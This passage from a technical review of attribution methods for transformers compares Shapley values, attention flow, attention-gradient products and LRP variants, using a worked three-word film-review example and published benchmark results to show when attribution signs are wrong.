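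The sum runs over every set S of tokens that doesn't contain i. The first factor is the fraction of all possible token orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i. The sum therefore equals the average change in the output when token i is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the tokens.

Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain an output as a sum with one term per input, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The terms sum to the output minus the output for an empty input, which is completeness again. An absent input gets zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs, its value can't fall. The theorem assumes v(S) is already defined, so a user still has to decide what the model should receive in place of an absent token.

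### What replaces an absent token, and how many runs it takes

In the original definition, v(S) is the expected output given only the inputs in S. Most networks can't run with gaps in their input, so Lundberg and Lee fill the gaps with values from other data and average the outputs, or insert the average value. Neither method works well for words. For text, the official SHAP software replaces an absent token with the tokenizer's mask token, or with "…" if the tokenizer has none, and does no averaging. For images, it blurs the missing region, fills it in from its surroundings or replaces it with a fixed value.

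The number of sets doubles with every token. Three tokens need 8 model runs and 15 tokens need 32,768, while the 196 patches of a typical vision transformer would need about 10⁵⁹. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general method, therefore draws a sample of sets, runs the model on each and fits a linear model to the outputs, much as LIME does. It gives a set with k of the n tokens present the weight

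(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of that size. With ten tokens, a set of one counts 70 times as much as a set of five. If the fit used every set, its coefficients would be exactly the Shapley values, and with a sample they are estimates.

Another shortcut is to arrange the tokens in a tree and switch whole groups on and off. This gives Owen values, which are related to Shapley values but depend on the tree. According to the documentation of SHAP's Partition explainer, the number of runs needed to compute them exactly with a balanced tree grows only with the square of the number of tokens. The text example in SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* and the picture example in SHAP's *image plot* both use this explainer.

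### The film review with words missing

We first assume that removing a word sets its attention weight to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. The score for any set of words is then the sum of their attention-gradient products. Each word adds the same amount regardless of which other words are present, so its Shapley value equals its product, which is +1.00 for "great", −0.90 for "awful" and +0.02 for "film".

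Suppose instead that the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, as the softmax would do if the word weren't in the text. The scores are now:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 (by convention) |
| great | 2 |
| awful | −3 |
| film | 0.1 |
| great, awful | 0.125 |
| great, film | 1.457 |
| awful, film | −1.76 |
| all three | 0.12 |

"Film" comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third. It arrives second, after "great" or after "awful", in a sixth of the orders each. Its Shapley value is

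⅓ × (0.1 − 0) + ⅙ × (1.457 − 2) + ⅙ × (−1.76 + 3) + ⅓ × (0.12 − 0.125)

= 0.033 − 0.090 + 0.207 − 0.002 ≈ +0.15

The same calculation gives about +2.04 for "great" and −2.07 for "awful", and the three values sum to 0.12.

When we removed only "film" from the complete review and rescaled the weights, the score rose by 0.005, so the word counted as opposing. Its Shapley value is positive and about thirty times as large, which makes it a supporting word. Most of that value comes from the case where "awful" is the only other word. "Film" then takes two fifths of the attention from "awful" and raises the score from −3 to −1.76, although its own push is only +0.1. Both signs are correct, because removal measures the word's effect in the full review, while the Shapley value averages its effect over the full review and shorter versions of it.

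The second sign also depends on the convention that an empty review scores 0. A softmax over no words is undefined, so someone has to choose this score. Raising it lowers every word's value by a third of the increase, and with an empty score of 0.5 the value for "film" would be −0.02.

A mask token creates a third situation, because it still receives attention. If we replace absent words with the zero vectors used for integrated gradients, each replacement has a match score of 0 and a push of 0:

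| Token | Attention-gradient product | Fall in score after removing one word and rescaling | Shapley value, weight lost | Shapley value, rescaled | Shapley value, zero vector inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | +1.00 | +1.880 | +1.00 | +2.04 | +1.24 |
| awful | −0.90 | −1.337 | −0.90 | −2.07 | −1.15 |
| film | +0.02 | −0.005 | +0.02 | +0.15 | +0.03 |

The last column matches integrated gradients with a zero baseline to two decimals. In this small network, the rule for absent words matters more than the choice between integrating along a line and averaging over combinations. Owen values also depend on the tree used. With rescaled weights, "film" gets +0.05 if the tree pairs "great" with "awful", and +0.20 if it pairs "awful" with "film".

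### Attention flow and Shapley values

Under the first rule, the products equaled the Shapley values only because the payoff was a plain sum. Any list of numbers is a list of Shapley values for the game in which each player adds its own number to the payoff. So calling an explanation a Shapley value means little without naming the payoff.

This matters for a result in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021). The paper first proves that raw attention weights can't be Shapley values unless every token receives the same attention. Shapley values must add up to the payoff, so the payoff would have to be the total attention. A token that attends to others gives out exactly 1 unit of attention, so it would add 1 to the payoff of any combination of tokens it joins. Its Shapley value would therefore be 1, however much attention it receives. A token in the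 input layer attends to nothing, and if it is absent, the other tokens receive its share, so its Shapley value would be zero. The proof extends to rollout.

Attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed alongside rollout, does better. It treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates the largest flow the network can carry. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that if the players are the tokens of one layer and the payoff is the total flow through them, each token's outflow is its Shapley value. The proof relies on calculating the flow only once, with all the tokens present, so that blocking a token removes only its own outflow. The proof for raw attention instead assumes that the other tokens receive the absent token's share. Our first two rules for the film review differ in the same way.

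The result doesn't connect attention flow to any class score. A flow is never negative and is the same for every class. In the one-head film review, the flows would be the attention weights, so "awful" would get +0.3 for both "positive" and "negative". Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the payoff doesn't reflect whether the prediction is correct, though they say it reflects the model's confidence. Their proof doesn't establish this, because the calculation uses only attention weights, not the model's output. They recommend attention flow partly because it inherits the guarantees of Shapley values, but these guarantees apply only to how the flow is divided.

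*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) calls the correspondence between its own version of the method and Shapley values trivial. It adds that the original construction may violate symmetry, which requires that players with equal contributions get equal values, because that construction can divide the payoff unequally between two equivalent tokens.

### Shapley values built from clipped products

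In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), Eggen and colleagues use a payoff that does depend on the class. They start from Grad-SAM's clipped products, averaged over all layers and heads. In the simplest of their three games, the payoff is the sum of these values in the classification token's row. As they point out, this is another plain sum, so calculating Shapley values adds nothing to the clipped products. The other two games use the attention between pairs of words.

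They compared these values with SHAP, Grad-SAM and raw attention on BERT models for three text datasets. They masked the highest-ranked 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability (comprehensiveness). In a separate test, they kept only the top 20% and checked whether the prediction survived, which gives an F1 score:

| Method | SST-2 film reviews (fall / F1) | IMDB film reviews (fall / F1) | AG News (fall / F1) |
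|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.070 / 0.630 | 0.039 / 0.570 | 0.020 / 0.746 |
| Raw attention, classification token's row | 0.134 / 0.735 | 0.133 / 0.752 | 0.087 / 0.897 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.152 / 0.804 | 0.115 / 0.782 | 0.086 / 0.895 |
| Clipped products, classification token's row | 0.227 / 0.845 | 0.236 / 0.812 | 0.144 / 0.928 |
| SHAP | 0.219 / 0.873 | 0.178 / 0.859 | 0.163 / 0.936 |

SHAP has the best F1 score on every dataset, but the clipped products come close with one forward and one backward pass. They also cause a larger fall than SHAP on IMDB. Eggen and colleagues could calculate exact Shapley values for the model's output on reviews of at most 15 tokens. These values caused a fall of 0.215, compared with 0.216 for SHAP and 0.209 for the clipped products.

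The study compared only rankings and ranked tokens by absolute value. This puts SHAP at the same disadvantage as raw attention in Serrano and Smith's tests, because a strongly opposing word can rank near the top, and masking it early raises the probability. A clipped map never ranks such a word at the top. This may explain some of SHAP's shortfall on IMDB, where long reviews often contain both praise and criticism. The study's image experiments measure how sensitive a vision transformer is to concepts such as stripes, and don't involve SHAP.

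### Hospital records

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six explanation methods on hospital records, with diagnosis codes and laboratory results as inputs. Their models predicted death, length of stay or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task they trained a recurrent network, the same network with an added attention layer, and a transformer. The attention-gradient method, which they call Chefer, works only on models with attention, so they could use it for six of the nine combinations of model and task.

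Fan and colleagues scored each method by multiplying comprehensiveness by 1 minus sufficiency, where sufficiency is the fall in probability when the model keeps only the important inputs. By this score, the attention-gradient method beat Kernel SHAP in five of the six combinations and integrated gradients in four. They attribute the method's weak result on the remaining combination to a poorly trained model, a transformer that predicted length of stay with 24% accuracy, compared with 58% or more for the other two networks. SHAP still beat a random ranking in all nine combinations, while LIME did worse than a random ranking in three.

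The paper doesn't report whether the attention-gradient map was clipped, although both methods published by Chefer and colleagues include clipping. The scores again depend only on which inputs a method ranks highly. A count of wins also leaves out the margins, and six combinations from three tasks are not much evidence. Kernel SHAP may have lost partly because it had too few model runs to estimate the Shapley values well. More runs would have taken much longer, and SHAP was already slow. Fan and colleagues interpreted only about 1,000 samples per task, and estimate that SHAP would take 300 hours for all 137,778 patients in the mortality dataset, or about 8 seconds per patient. The attention-gradient method was about 15 times as fast as integrated gradients, which was itself faster than both SHAP and LIME.

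### ViT-Shapley

A different way to reduce the cost is to train a second network that predicts the Shapley values. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, did this in two steps:

1. They hid random patches from a vision transformer and fine-tuned it to give the same predictions as the original network gave for the whole picture. They blocked attention to the hidden patches before the softmax in every layer, so the remaining weights were rescaled, as in the second version of the film review.
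2. They trained another vision transformer, called ViT-Shapley, to output one value per patch and class. The training error was the difference between the sum of the values for a random set of patches and the change in output that those patches caused.

Training the second network took about 19 hours for ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. After that, it explained a picture for all ten classes in 10 milliseconds. Kernel SHAP needed about 120,000 model runs per picture to reach the same accuracy, or 40,000 with a better sampling scheme. It took between 30 minutes and two hours to converge. ViT-Shapley's values for the correct class had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the converged values, so they are good estimates, but some signs could still be wrong.

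Covert and colleagues compared ViT-Shapley with Chefer and colleagues' Transformer Attribution, which they label LRP. They don't discuss clipping, but they used an implementation from Chefer and colleagues, whose published method clips. In the first two tests, they inserted or deleted patches in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the class's probability. In the third, they removed random sets of patches and calculated the correlation between the fall in probability and the sum of the removed values. These are the ImageNette results, first for the correct class and then for the nine others:

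| Method | Inserting (higher is better) | Deleting (lower is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution, correct class | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.705 |
| Integrated gradients, correct class | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.403 |
| ViT-Shapley, correct class | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.711 |
| Random order, correct class | 0.951 | 0.951 | – |
| Transformer Attribution, other classes | 0.004 | 0.022 | −0.680 |
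| Integrated gradients, other classes | 0.008 | 0.004 | +0.294 |
| ViT-Shapley, other classes | 0.093 | 0.001 | +0.672 |
| Random order, other classes | 0.005 | 0.005 | – |

Transformer Attribution ranks second in this table for the correct class, but for the other classes it does worse than chance when patches are deleted. Its maps tend to look alike for every class, so deleting the highest-ranked patches probably removes the real object, which makes a wrong class more likely.

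The correlations are the closest the three studies come to testing signs. In a picture of a church, removing patches usually raises the probability of "parachute", because the probability of the correct class falls. A map without negative values implies that removing more patches will lower the probability of "parachute" further, so its correlation is strongly negative almost regardless of which patches it highlights. Other methods with only non-negative values, including SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture), also scored about −0.68. These methods had scored about +0.70 for the correct class, even though SmoothGrad's ranking was no better than random there. The correlation therefore mainly measures whether most values have the right sign, and is a poor test of individual patches. It does show how much clipping negative values harms a map meant to explain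 why a model rejected a class, but Covert and colleagues didn't test a signed attention-gradient map.

The tests also favor ViT-Shapley, because they remove patches the same way its training did and use the same fine-tuned classifier. Removing patches always creates unnatural inputs, but that classifier at least reduces the problem.

### When two methods give different signs

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 19 said that two explanations disagree if their top inputs have different signs. One of them had seen one method count a bankruptcy in favor of a loan denial and another count it against. To measure such conflicts, Krishna and colleagues take the k inputs with the largest absolute values from each explanation and calculate

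sign agreement = (inputs in both lists with the same sign) / k

In the film review, the attention-gradient products and the effects of removing single words have a sign agreement of 2/3 with k = 3, because they differ on "film". Both are exact, but they measure different things about the same network, so a low score doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong.

The score can also fall when no signs conflict. With k = 2, the signed products and the rescaled Shapley values agree completely on the top two words, "great" and "awful". Clipping the products sets "awful" to zero, and "film" takes its place. The lists then share only "great", so the agreement falls to 1/2. A clipped map will often score poorly against SHAP for this reason alone.

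The signs may also differ because the two methods explain different outputs, which is worth checking before treating the difference as an error. SHAP's sentiment example converts probabilities into log-odds because probabilities don't add up well. With two classes, the log-odds measure one class's lead over the other, and an input can have a different sign for that lead than for a single class score.

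Agreement is also weak evidence, since two methods may agree because they make the same choices. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes Kernel SHAP as one way of fitting a simple model to a complicated one, defined by how it alters the input, weights the altered inputs and measures the error. On images divided into regions, Krishna and colleagues found a sign agreement of 0.92 between Kernel SHAP and LIME, which work in similar ways. But on news texts, most pairs among their six methods matched in both sign and rank for fewer than 10% of the top words. None of the six used attention, so these figures don't show how often attention-gradient maps would disagree with SHAP. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanations part of a model's training, so a high agreement score may be a result of that training.

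People tend to settle such conflicts by reputation. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, the participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of the responses about how they resolve disagreements, they relied on arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favorite method, or didn't know what to do.

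## When does the gradient give the wrong direction?

The attention-gradient product is based on a linear approximation of the class score as a function of the attention weight. This approximation is exact in the one-layer film review example, but in a deeper network the score may switch between rising and falling as the weight goes from its current value to zero. The product can then have the wrong sign even though the gradient is correct.

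### Curvature

Suppose the class score depends on one attention weight a as

s = a − 1.2a²

and the weight is 0.5. The score is 0.2, and setting the weight to zero would lower it to 0, so the token supports the class. But the gradient is 1 − 2.4a = −0.2, so the product is −0.1 and labels the token as opposing. The score climbs until a reaches about 0.42 and falls after that. The gradient describes only the falling part, whereas the token's contribution comes from the whole stretch. Integrating from zero, as Hao and colleagues do, adds up the slopes over the whole stretch and gives +0.2.

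The second derivative can also correct the estimate:

fall in score when a goes to zero ≈ a·s′ − ½a²·s″

Here the extra term is +0.3, which changes the estimate from −0.1 to +0.2. The corrected value is exact only because the score has no higher powers of a. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) apply the same correction to attribution patching, which estimates how the output would change if an internal value were replaced by its value on a second, altered input. The attention-gradient product is the same kind of estimate, with zero as the replacement. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the extra term by the size of the original estimate and call the result a reliability score, which is 3 in this example. When the reliability score is around 1, curvature can already change an estimate's size or sign.

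An attention weight enters the output of its own head linearly, so any curvature must come from later steps. Neurons have a curved function of their own, but Zhang and Wang found that later steps matter most for them too. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting for the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than not correcting.

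They compared the estimates with exact replacement on a task where a language model has to complete a sentence with the right name. The error below is the average for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Method | GPT-2 | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 18.1% | 22.3% |
| One second-order correction | 12.0% | 47.5% |
| Correction in five smaller steps | 3.0% | 18.0% |
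| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 3.3% | 17.3% |

In Pythia-410M, the replacement changed the internal values so much that a single correction overshot. With a threshold of 0.3, the reliability score caught 89% of the estimates in Pythia-410M that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that bad. These figures measure the size of the errors, so they don't show how many signs were wrong.

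### Saturated attention

The gradient before the softmax, A_j(∇A_j − Σ_k A_k∇A_k), is near 0 when A_j is close to 0. It is also near 0 when A_j is close to 1, because the weighted average Σ_k A_k∇A_k is then almost equal to ∇A_j. The softmax is saturated in both cases, so a small change in the match score barely affects the output, but a large change may affect it a lot.

Suppose a head in layer 5 attends to two positions. The first has a match score of 8 and a push of +2, and the second has a match score of 0 and a push of −3. The first position gets 99.97% of the attention. If its match score fell to 0, each position would get half and the class score would drop by 2.5, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.013.

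The attention-gradient product for layer 5 avoids this problem because its gradient doesn't pass through the layer 5 softmax, but the gradient for an earlier layer does. Suppose an attention weight in layer 3 supplies the whole match score of 8 and also lowers the class score by 0.1 through another route. Its product is about −0.09, the sum of −0.1 from that route and 0.013 through the softmax. The weight therefore looks like opposing evidence, even though removing it would lower the class score by 2.4.

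Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found many such misses in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Among the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were many queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot. Their correction recalculates the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it:

estimated change = Σ_k (new A_k − old A_k)·∇A_k

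For the head in layer 5, this formula gives the full drop of 2.5. It resembles the attention-gradient product but uses the actual change in attention instead of the whole attention weight. It handles only the softmax directly after the query or key, so it can still miss an effect when a later head is saturated.

### Words that stand in for one another

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, rewrite the gradient before the softmax as a sum of comparisons:

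∂s/∂e_j = A_j Σ_k A_k(∇A_j − ∇A_k)

In one example, two tokens each have an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 1, and a third has a weight and value of 0. The gradients for the first two tokens are zero because their values are equal. Removing either one also leaves the output unchanged, because its attention moves to the other. Removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

If one of the two values is slightly lower, that token's gradient turns negative, as it did for "fun" next to "great" in the earlier review. The attention-gradient products stay positive, but as with saturation, products from earlier layers can be wrong if their effect passes through this softmax.

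Edin and colleagues flatten the softmax during the backward pass by using a temperature of 2. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the gradient for either of the first two tokens depends on the product 0.495 × 0.01, or about 0.005. Flattening raises this product to about 0.031, so the comparison with the third token counts for more. (BiCAM uses the same temperature, but on the weights that multiply the gradient, not on the gradient itself.)

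They found this kind of redundancy in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 instances per input, depending on the model and dataset. But they call their repair naive because it assumes all the interacting match scores change together, which may not be true of a particular removal.

Their complete method, GIM, includes two other changes described below. It did best on a benchmark that keeps only a model's highest-scoring connections and measures how well the reduced model performs. It averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the runner-up among methods tested on every task. On a second measure, which ignores the signs of the scores, it only equaled that runner-up. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at telling positive from negative contributions. This is plausible, but they didn't compare the signs of individual scores with measured effects.

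Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The two results are compatible because Zhang and Wang measured the effect of replacing one head at a time, while GIM estimates the effect of changing several parts together. These effects differ for the pair of tokens above, so one number can't match both.

### Layer normalization

Transformers regularly rescale each token's vector by subtracting the mean of its coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation. This is layer normalization, and the division can reverse a sign. Take a simplified version that only divides by the vector's length. One token contributes 3 to the first coordinate, another contributes 1 to the second, and the class score adds the two coordinates after the division:

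s = (x₁ + x₂) / √(x₁² + x₂²) = 4/√10 ≈ 1.26

Removing either token leaves a single coordinate, which the division turns into 1. The score falls by 0.26 in each case, so both tokens support the class. But their attention-gradient products are −0.19 and +0.19. The larger contribution gets the negative product because increasing it slightly also increases the divisor, which shrinks the smaller contribution and lowers the score by more than the increase raises it. The two products must sum to zero because scaling the whole vector doesn't change the output.

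Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove a similar result for gradient times input. They work with layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind Transformer Attribution. It aims for conservation, which means that the values below a step add up to the values above it. For layer normalization, gradient times input gives

sum below = (1 − Var/(ε + Var)) × sum above

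where Var is the variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The bracket is almost zero, so nearly all the relevance disappears.

Attention also breaks conservation. In the film review, gradient times input summed to 0.60, but the score was 0.12. The excess of 0.48 is the attention-weighted covariance between the match scores and the pushes. Ali and colleagues' formula counts this covariance twice because their query also depends on the input.

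They fix both steps by treating the attention weights and the divisor as constants during the backward pass, then calculating gradient times input as usual. In the normalization example, the two tokens get +0.95 and +0.32, which sum to the score. In the film review, the results equal the attention-gradient products. The method therefore extends those products to many layers and, unlike a signed rollout, doesn't multiply signs twice. The drawback is that a word that affects the output only by drawing attention, like "um" in the earlier example, gets zero.

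Ali and colleagues tested the rankings by replacing every word of a text with an unknown-word marker, restoring the words from the highest-ranked down, and measuring the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. On SST-2 film reviews, gradient times input scored 0.847 and GAE scored 0.821. Holding attention constant raised the gradient times input score to 0.855, holding the normalization divisor constant raised it to 0.907, and doing both raised it to 0.908. Normalization was evidently the bigger problem for these rankings.

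### Should relevance pass through the attention weights?

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that constant attention weights leave out part of what the model does. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, set out the two rules that AttnLRP uses instead. When attention weights multiply values, each side gets half of the relevance. For the softmax, the relevance of a match score is

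R(e_j) = e_j (R(A_j) − A_j Σ_k R(A_k))

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that this is gradient times input for the softmax. With a fixed query, the scores for the film review are +0.93, −0.64 and +0.01, exactly half of its gradient times input.

The equal split prevents double counting, and GIM halves its gradients for the same reason. In Edin and colleagues' example, an input of 3 is multiplied by 4 and by 5, and the two results are multiplied together. The product is 180, but gradient times input gives 360. Double counting can also reverse the sign. If the same input adds 200 to the class score by another path and the product is subtracted from that score, the true effect is +20 but the estimate is −160.

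However, You et al. show that the way credit is split among the inputs depends on how a programmer groups a calculation. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying 2 and 3 first assigns a credit of 6 to each of them and 12 to the 4. Multiplying 3 and 4 first assigns 12 to the 2 and 6 to each of the others. With either grouping, setting any one of the three numbers to zero reduces the product from 24 to 0.

They also compared both methods with the measured effect of masking one token at a time in BERT. On SST-2, the correlation was 0.52 with constant attention and 0.22 with AttnLRP, but on longer IMDB reviews they were almost equal (0.26 and 0.25). Integrated gradients scored −0.05 on SST-2 and 0.00 on IMDB. These correlations depend partly on signs, so they are more relevant here than rankings. However, You and colleagues normalized every map to sum to 1. If they divided by the plain sum, this reversed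 all the signs in any map with a negative total, which may have lowered some of the scores.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) provides another comparison, for a vision transformer. It describes relevance propagation as a game in which two players route a score back through the network. Like Ali and colleagues' method, the game holds attention constant and sends relevance only through the values. When ordinary gradients replaced this rule throughout the attention block, the measure of how well the map stayed on the labeled object fell from 0.711 to 0.624.

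That result favors treating attention as constant for locating objects, but a faithful map can highlight the background if the network used it. In the same paper, AttnLRP, which sends relevance through the attention weights, was best at finding pixels whose removal hurt the prediction. After removal of up to 20% of the pixels, it scored 6.43, compared with 7.48 for the game method and 7.62 for GAE (lower is better). The choice of method therefore depends on the purpose, and neither measure tests the direction assigned to individual inputs.

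Conservation may also fail before the first attention layer. According to *Revisiting LRP*, earlier versions of LRP for transformers lose some of the relevance there because they ignore the positional information that the network adds to each token.

### Later layers that compensate

When a component disappears, later layers may change what they do. Edin and colleagues list backup attention heads among the known causes. Suppose a component adds a to the score, and a backup head adds something only if a drops below 0.9:

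s = a + 1.2 × max(0, 0.9 − a)

When a = 1, the backup head is off, so the gradient is 1 and the product is +1. Setting a to zero turns the backup head on and raises the score from 1 to 1.08. Removal therefore gives the component an attribution of −0.08, even though the component supplied the whole score in the actual run. Integrating the gradient from zero gives the same value. In this case, the product better describes what happened in the run, but removal better predicts what would happen without the component.

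Compensation can also be active already, in which case the gradient reflects it. If a component adds 1.0 directly and later layers cancel 0.9 of that, its total effect is +0.1. An estimate that overstates the cancellation by 20% gives 1.0 − 1.08 = −0.08, which has the wrong sign. Kramár and colleagues discuss such cancellation as a reason why attribution patching misses important components. In two of the three badly missed neurons they examined, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which suggests strong cancellation.

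GradDrop stops opposing effects from canceling by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, repeating the estimate for every layer and averaging the absolute values, but this discards the signs. It helped less when results were averaged over many inputs, because the cancellation varied from input to input, but a map that explains a single prediction has no other inputs to average over.

| Repair | Problem it addresses | Approximate cost | Keeps signs? |
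|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order correction | Curvature | 2 backward passes per head, or 10 with five steps | Yes |
| Recalculated softmax | Saturated attention | Under 2 extra forward passes for all queries and keys | Yes |
| GradDrop | Canceling effects | 1 backward pass per layer | No |
| GIM | Redundant words, normalization, double counting | 1 modified backward pass | Yes |
| Constant attention and divisor | Lost or excess relevance | 1 backward pass, often faster than usual | Yes |
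| AttnLRP | Relevance through attention | About 1 backward pass | Yes |

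## Do the signs agree with what happens when an input is removed?

The gradient can give the wrong direction in a deep network, but the formulas don't show how often this happens. In 2022, Liu and colleagues measured it by removing the input with the largest attribution and checking whether the model's confidence moved in the direction implied by the attribution's sign. For the attention-gradient product, the sign was wrong in about 7% of cases in networks with an attention layer on top, and in about 29% of cases in two transformers. These figures cover only the input with the largest attribution in each map, and no published study appears to have repeated the test on models from 2025 or 2026.

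### The faithfulness violation test

For each text or image, the test has three steps:

1. Calculate the map for the class that the model predicts, and find the input x* with the largest absolute value.
2. Remove x* and calculate ΔC, the model's confidence in that class before the removal minus its confidence afterwards.
3. Count a violation if ΔC and the value of x* have opposite signs.

If x* has a positive value, confidence should fall when x* is removed, so ΔC should also be positive. The violation rate is the share of cases in which the two signs disagree. Liu and colleagues average it over three kinds of removal: cutting the token out, zeroing its attention weight, and masking it. For a region of an image, the mask is a vector of zeros.

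The tests covered nine explanation methods on nine datasets and six tasks: rating reviews, sorting articles by topic, recognizing paraphrases, judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about short stories, and answering questions about images. Four of the eight models were text networks that combined a recurrent or convolutional encoder with one of two attention formulas. The other four answered questions about images, and only two, VisualBERT and LXMERT, were transformers.

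Existing measures of faithfulness barely detected wrong signs. For LXMERT, Liu and colleagues compared groups of cases with different violation rates and found almost the same scores for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and two other measures, even between groups with no violations and groups in which every case was a violation. They think this is because these measures cover many inputs at once. The second-ranked input usually had the right sign, which hid the wrong sign on the top-ranked input.

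### The rates for nine methods

These are the average violation rates, with a random map for comparison. Partial LRP stops propagating relevance at the last layer's attention heads and averages over them.

| Method | Six other networks | Two transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Attention × vector length | 0.244 | 0.423 |
| Gradient times input | 0.121 | 0.501 |
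| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Attention-gradient product | 0.069 | 0.287 |
| Partial LRP | – | 0.461 |
| Rollout | – | 0.434 |
| Transformer Attribution | – | 0.265 |
| GAE | – | 0.212 |

A map with random signs would be wrong about half the time. The random maps did slightly better, probably because their values were all positive, like attention weights. If so, their error rates of 0.425 and 0.468 are the shares of randomly chosen inputs whose removal raised the model's confidence. In the transformers, raw attention (0.454) was then hardly better than calling a randomly chosen input supporting, and the signs of gradient times input were no better than random signs.

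The product had the lowest rate in the simpler networks, but Liu and colleagues' averages show its rate was 22 points higher in the transformers. Their text puts the increase at 14 points, which matches the difference between the product's rate in the simpler networks (0.069) and GAE's rate in the transformers (0.212).

Differences other than architecture may explain some of the increase. Both transformers answered questions about images, while the other average includes many text tasks. In the transformers, the product also used only the last attention layer, whereas GAE used all of them. But a separate experiment suggests that depth contributes. When Liu and colleagues added nonlinear layers to the four text networks, the violation rate rose for almost every method on both review datasets. This would be expected if errors in the linear approximation build up from layer to layer.

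The violation rate for integrated gradients ranged from 4% in one of the image models to 23% in a convolutional text network, and averaged 42% in the transformers. The attributions still sum to the correct total when a violation occurs, so completeness does little to prevent a wrong sign on the most important input. A method can also rank inputs well and still get their signs wrong. In the transformers, accuracy fell faster when inputs were masked in order of raw attention than in order of the product (an area under the curve of 0.477 against 0.538), although raw attention had a much higher violation rate.

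### How much of the improvement comes from the sign?

On three datasets, Liu and colleagues also tested two incomplete versions of the product. One multiplies each attention weight by the sign of its gradient, and the other by the gradient's absolute value. Both did worse than the full product, so the researchers conclude that a method must be able to identify direction.

Multiplying by the absolute value leaves the size of every product unchanged, so the test picks the same x* as for the full product but always treats it as supporting. Multiplying by the sign leaves the size of every attention weight unchanged, so the test picks the same x* as for raw attention but takes the direction from the gradient. The four versions therefore combine two ways of choosing an input with two ways of giving it a sign:

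| Input chosen by | Sign | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | Always positive (raw attention) | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention weight | From the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Size of the product | Always positive | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Size of the product | From the gradient (full product) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

(This is exact only if each input has a single attention weight. With several heads, taking absolute values before averaging can change which input comes first.)

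On Yelp, choosing a different input lowers the rate by 16 points when the sign is always positive and by 14 points when the sign comes from the gradient, an average of 15. The same calculation gives 14 points for the sign. On VQA 2.0, the choice of input accounts for 18 points and the sign for 16. On AG News, they account for 18 and 7. So at least half of the improvement over raw attention comes from the product being better at finding an input that supports the prediction, not from negative values.

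The signs are still informative. On Yelp, the input with the largest product opposed the prediction in 15% of cases (third row), and the full product had the wrong sign in only 2%. Even if all of those errors were opposing inputs marked as supporting, the sign was correct for about 13 out of every 15 opposing inputs, or 87%. The same reasoning gives at least 76% on VQA 2.0 and 57% on AG News, where opposing inputs were rarer. This is better evidence for the negative values than any of the masking tests described so far, because it depends on direction as well as order.

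In the second row, for the input that gets the most attention, the gradient's sign was wrong more often, in 16% to 27% of cases. Such an input can have a gradient close to zero, like "film" in the three-word review, so a small error can reverse the sign. The rates of 2% to 6% apply to the largest value in a map, where the sign is probably most reliable. A user who asks about a different word can expect more mistakes.

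### How a map can pass without correct signs

In the film review, raw attention and the product both rank "great" first. Removing that word lowers the score, so both maps pass the test, as would a clipped map. The test doesn't cover "awful", which appears as support in the raw attention map and is left out of the clipped one.

This matters for the two lowest rates in the transformers. Liu and colleagues describe GAE in their appendix as another form of the attention-gradient product that covers all layers, and don't mention clipping. The published versions of GAE and Transformer Attribution both clip. If Liu and colleagues used them unchanged, the rate of 0.212 means GAE's top input opposed the prediction in 21% of cases, but it doesn't measure anything about negative values. In their transformer tests, the only attention-gradient map that clearly had signs was the last layer's product, with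 a rate of 0.287.

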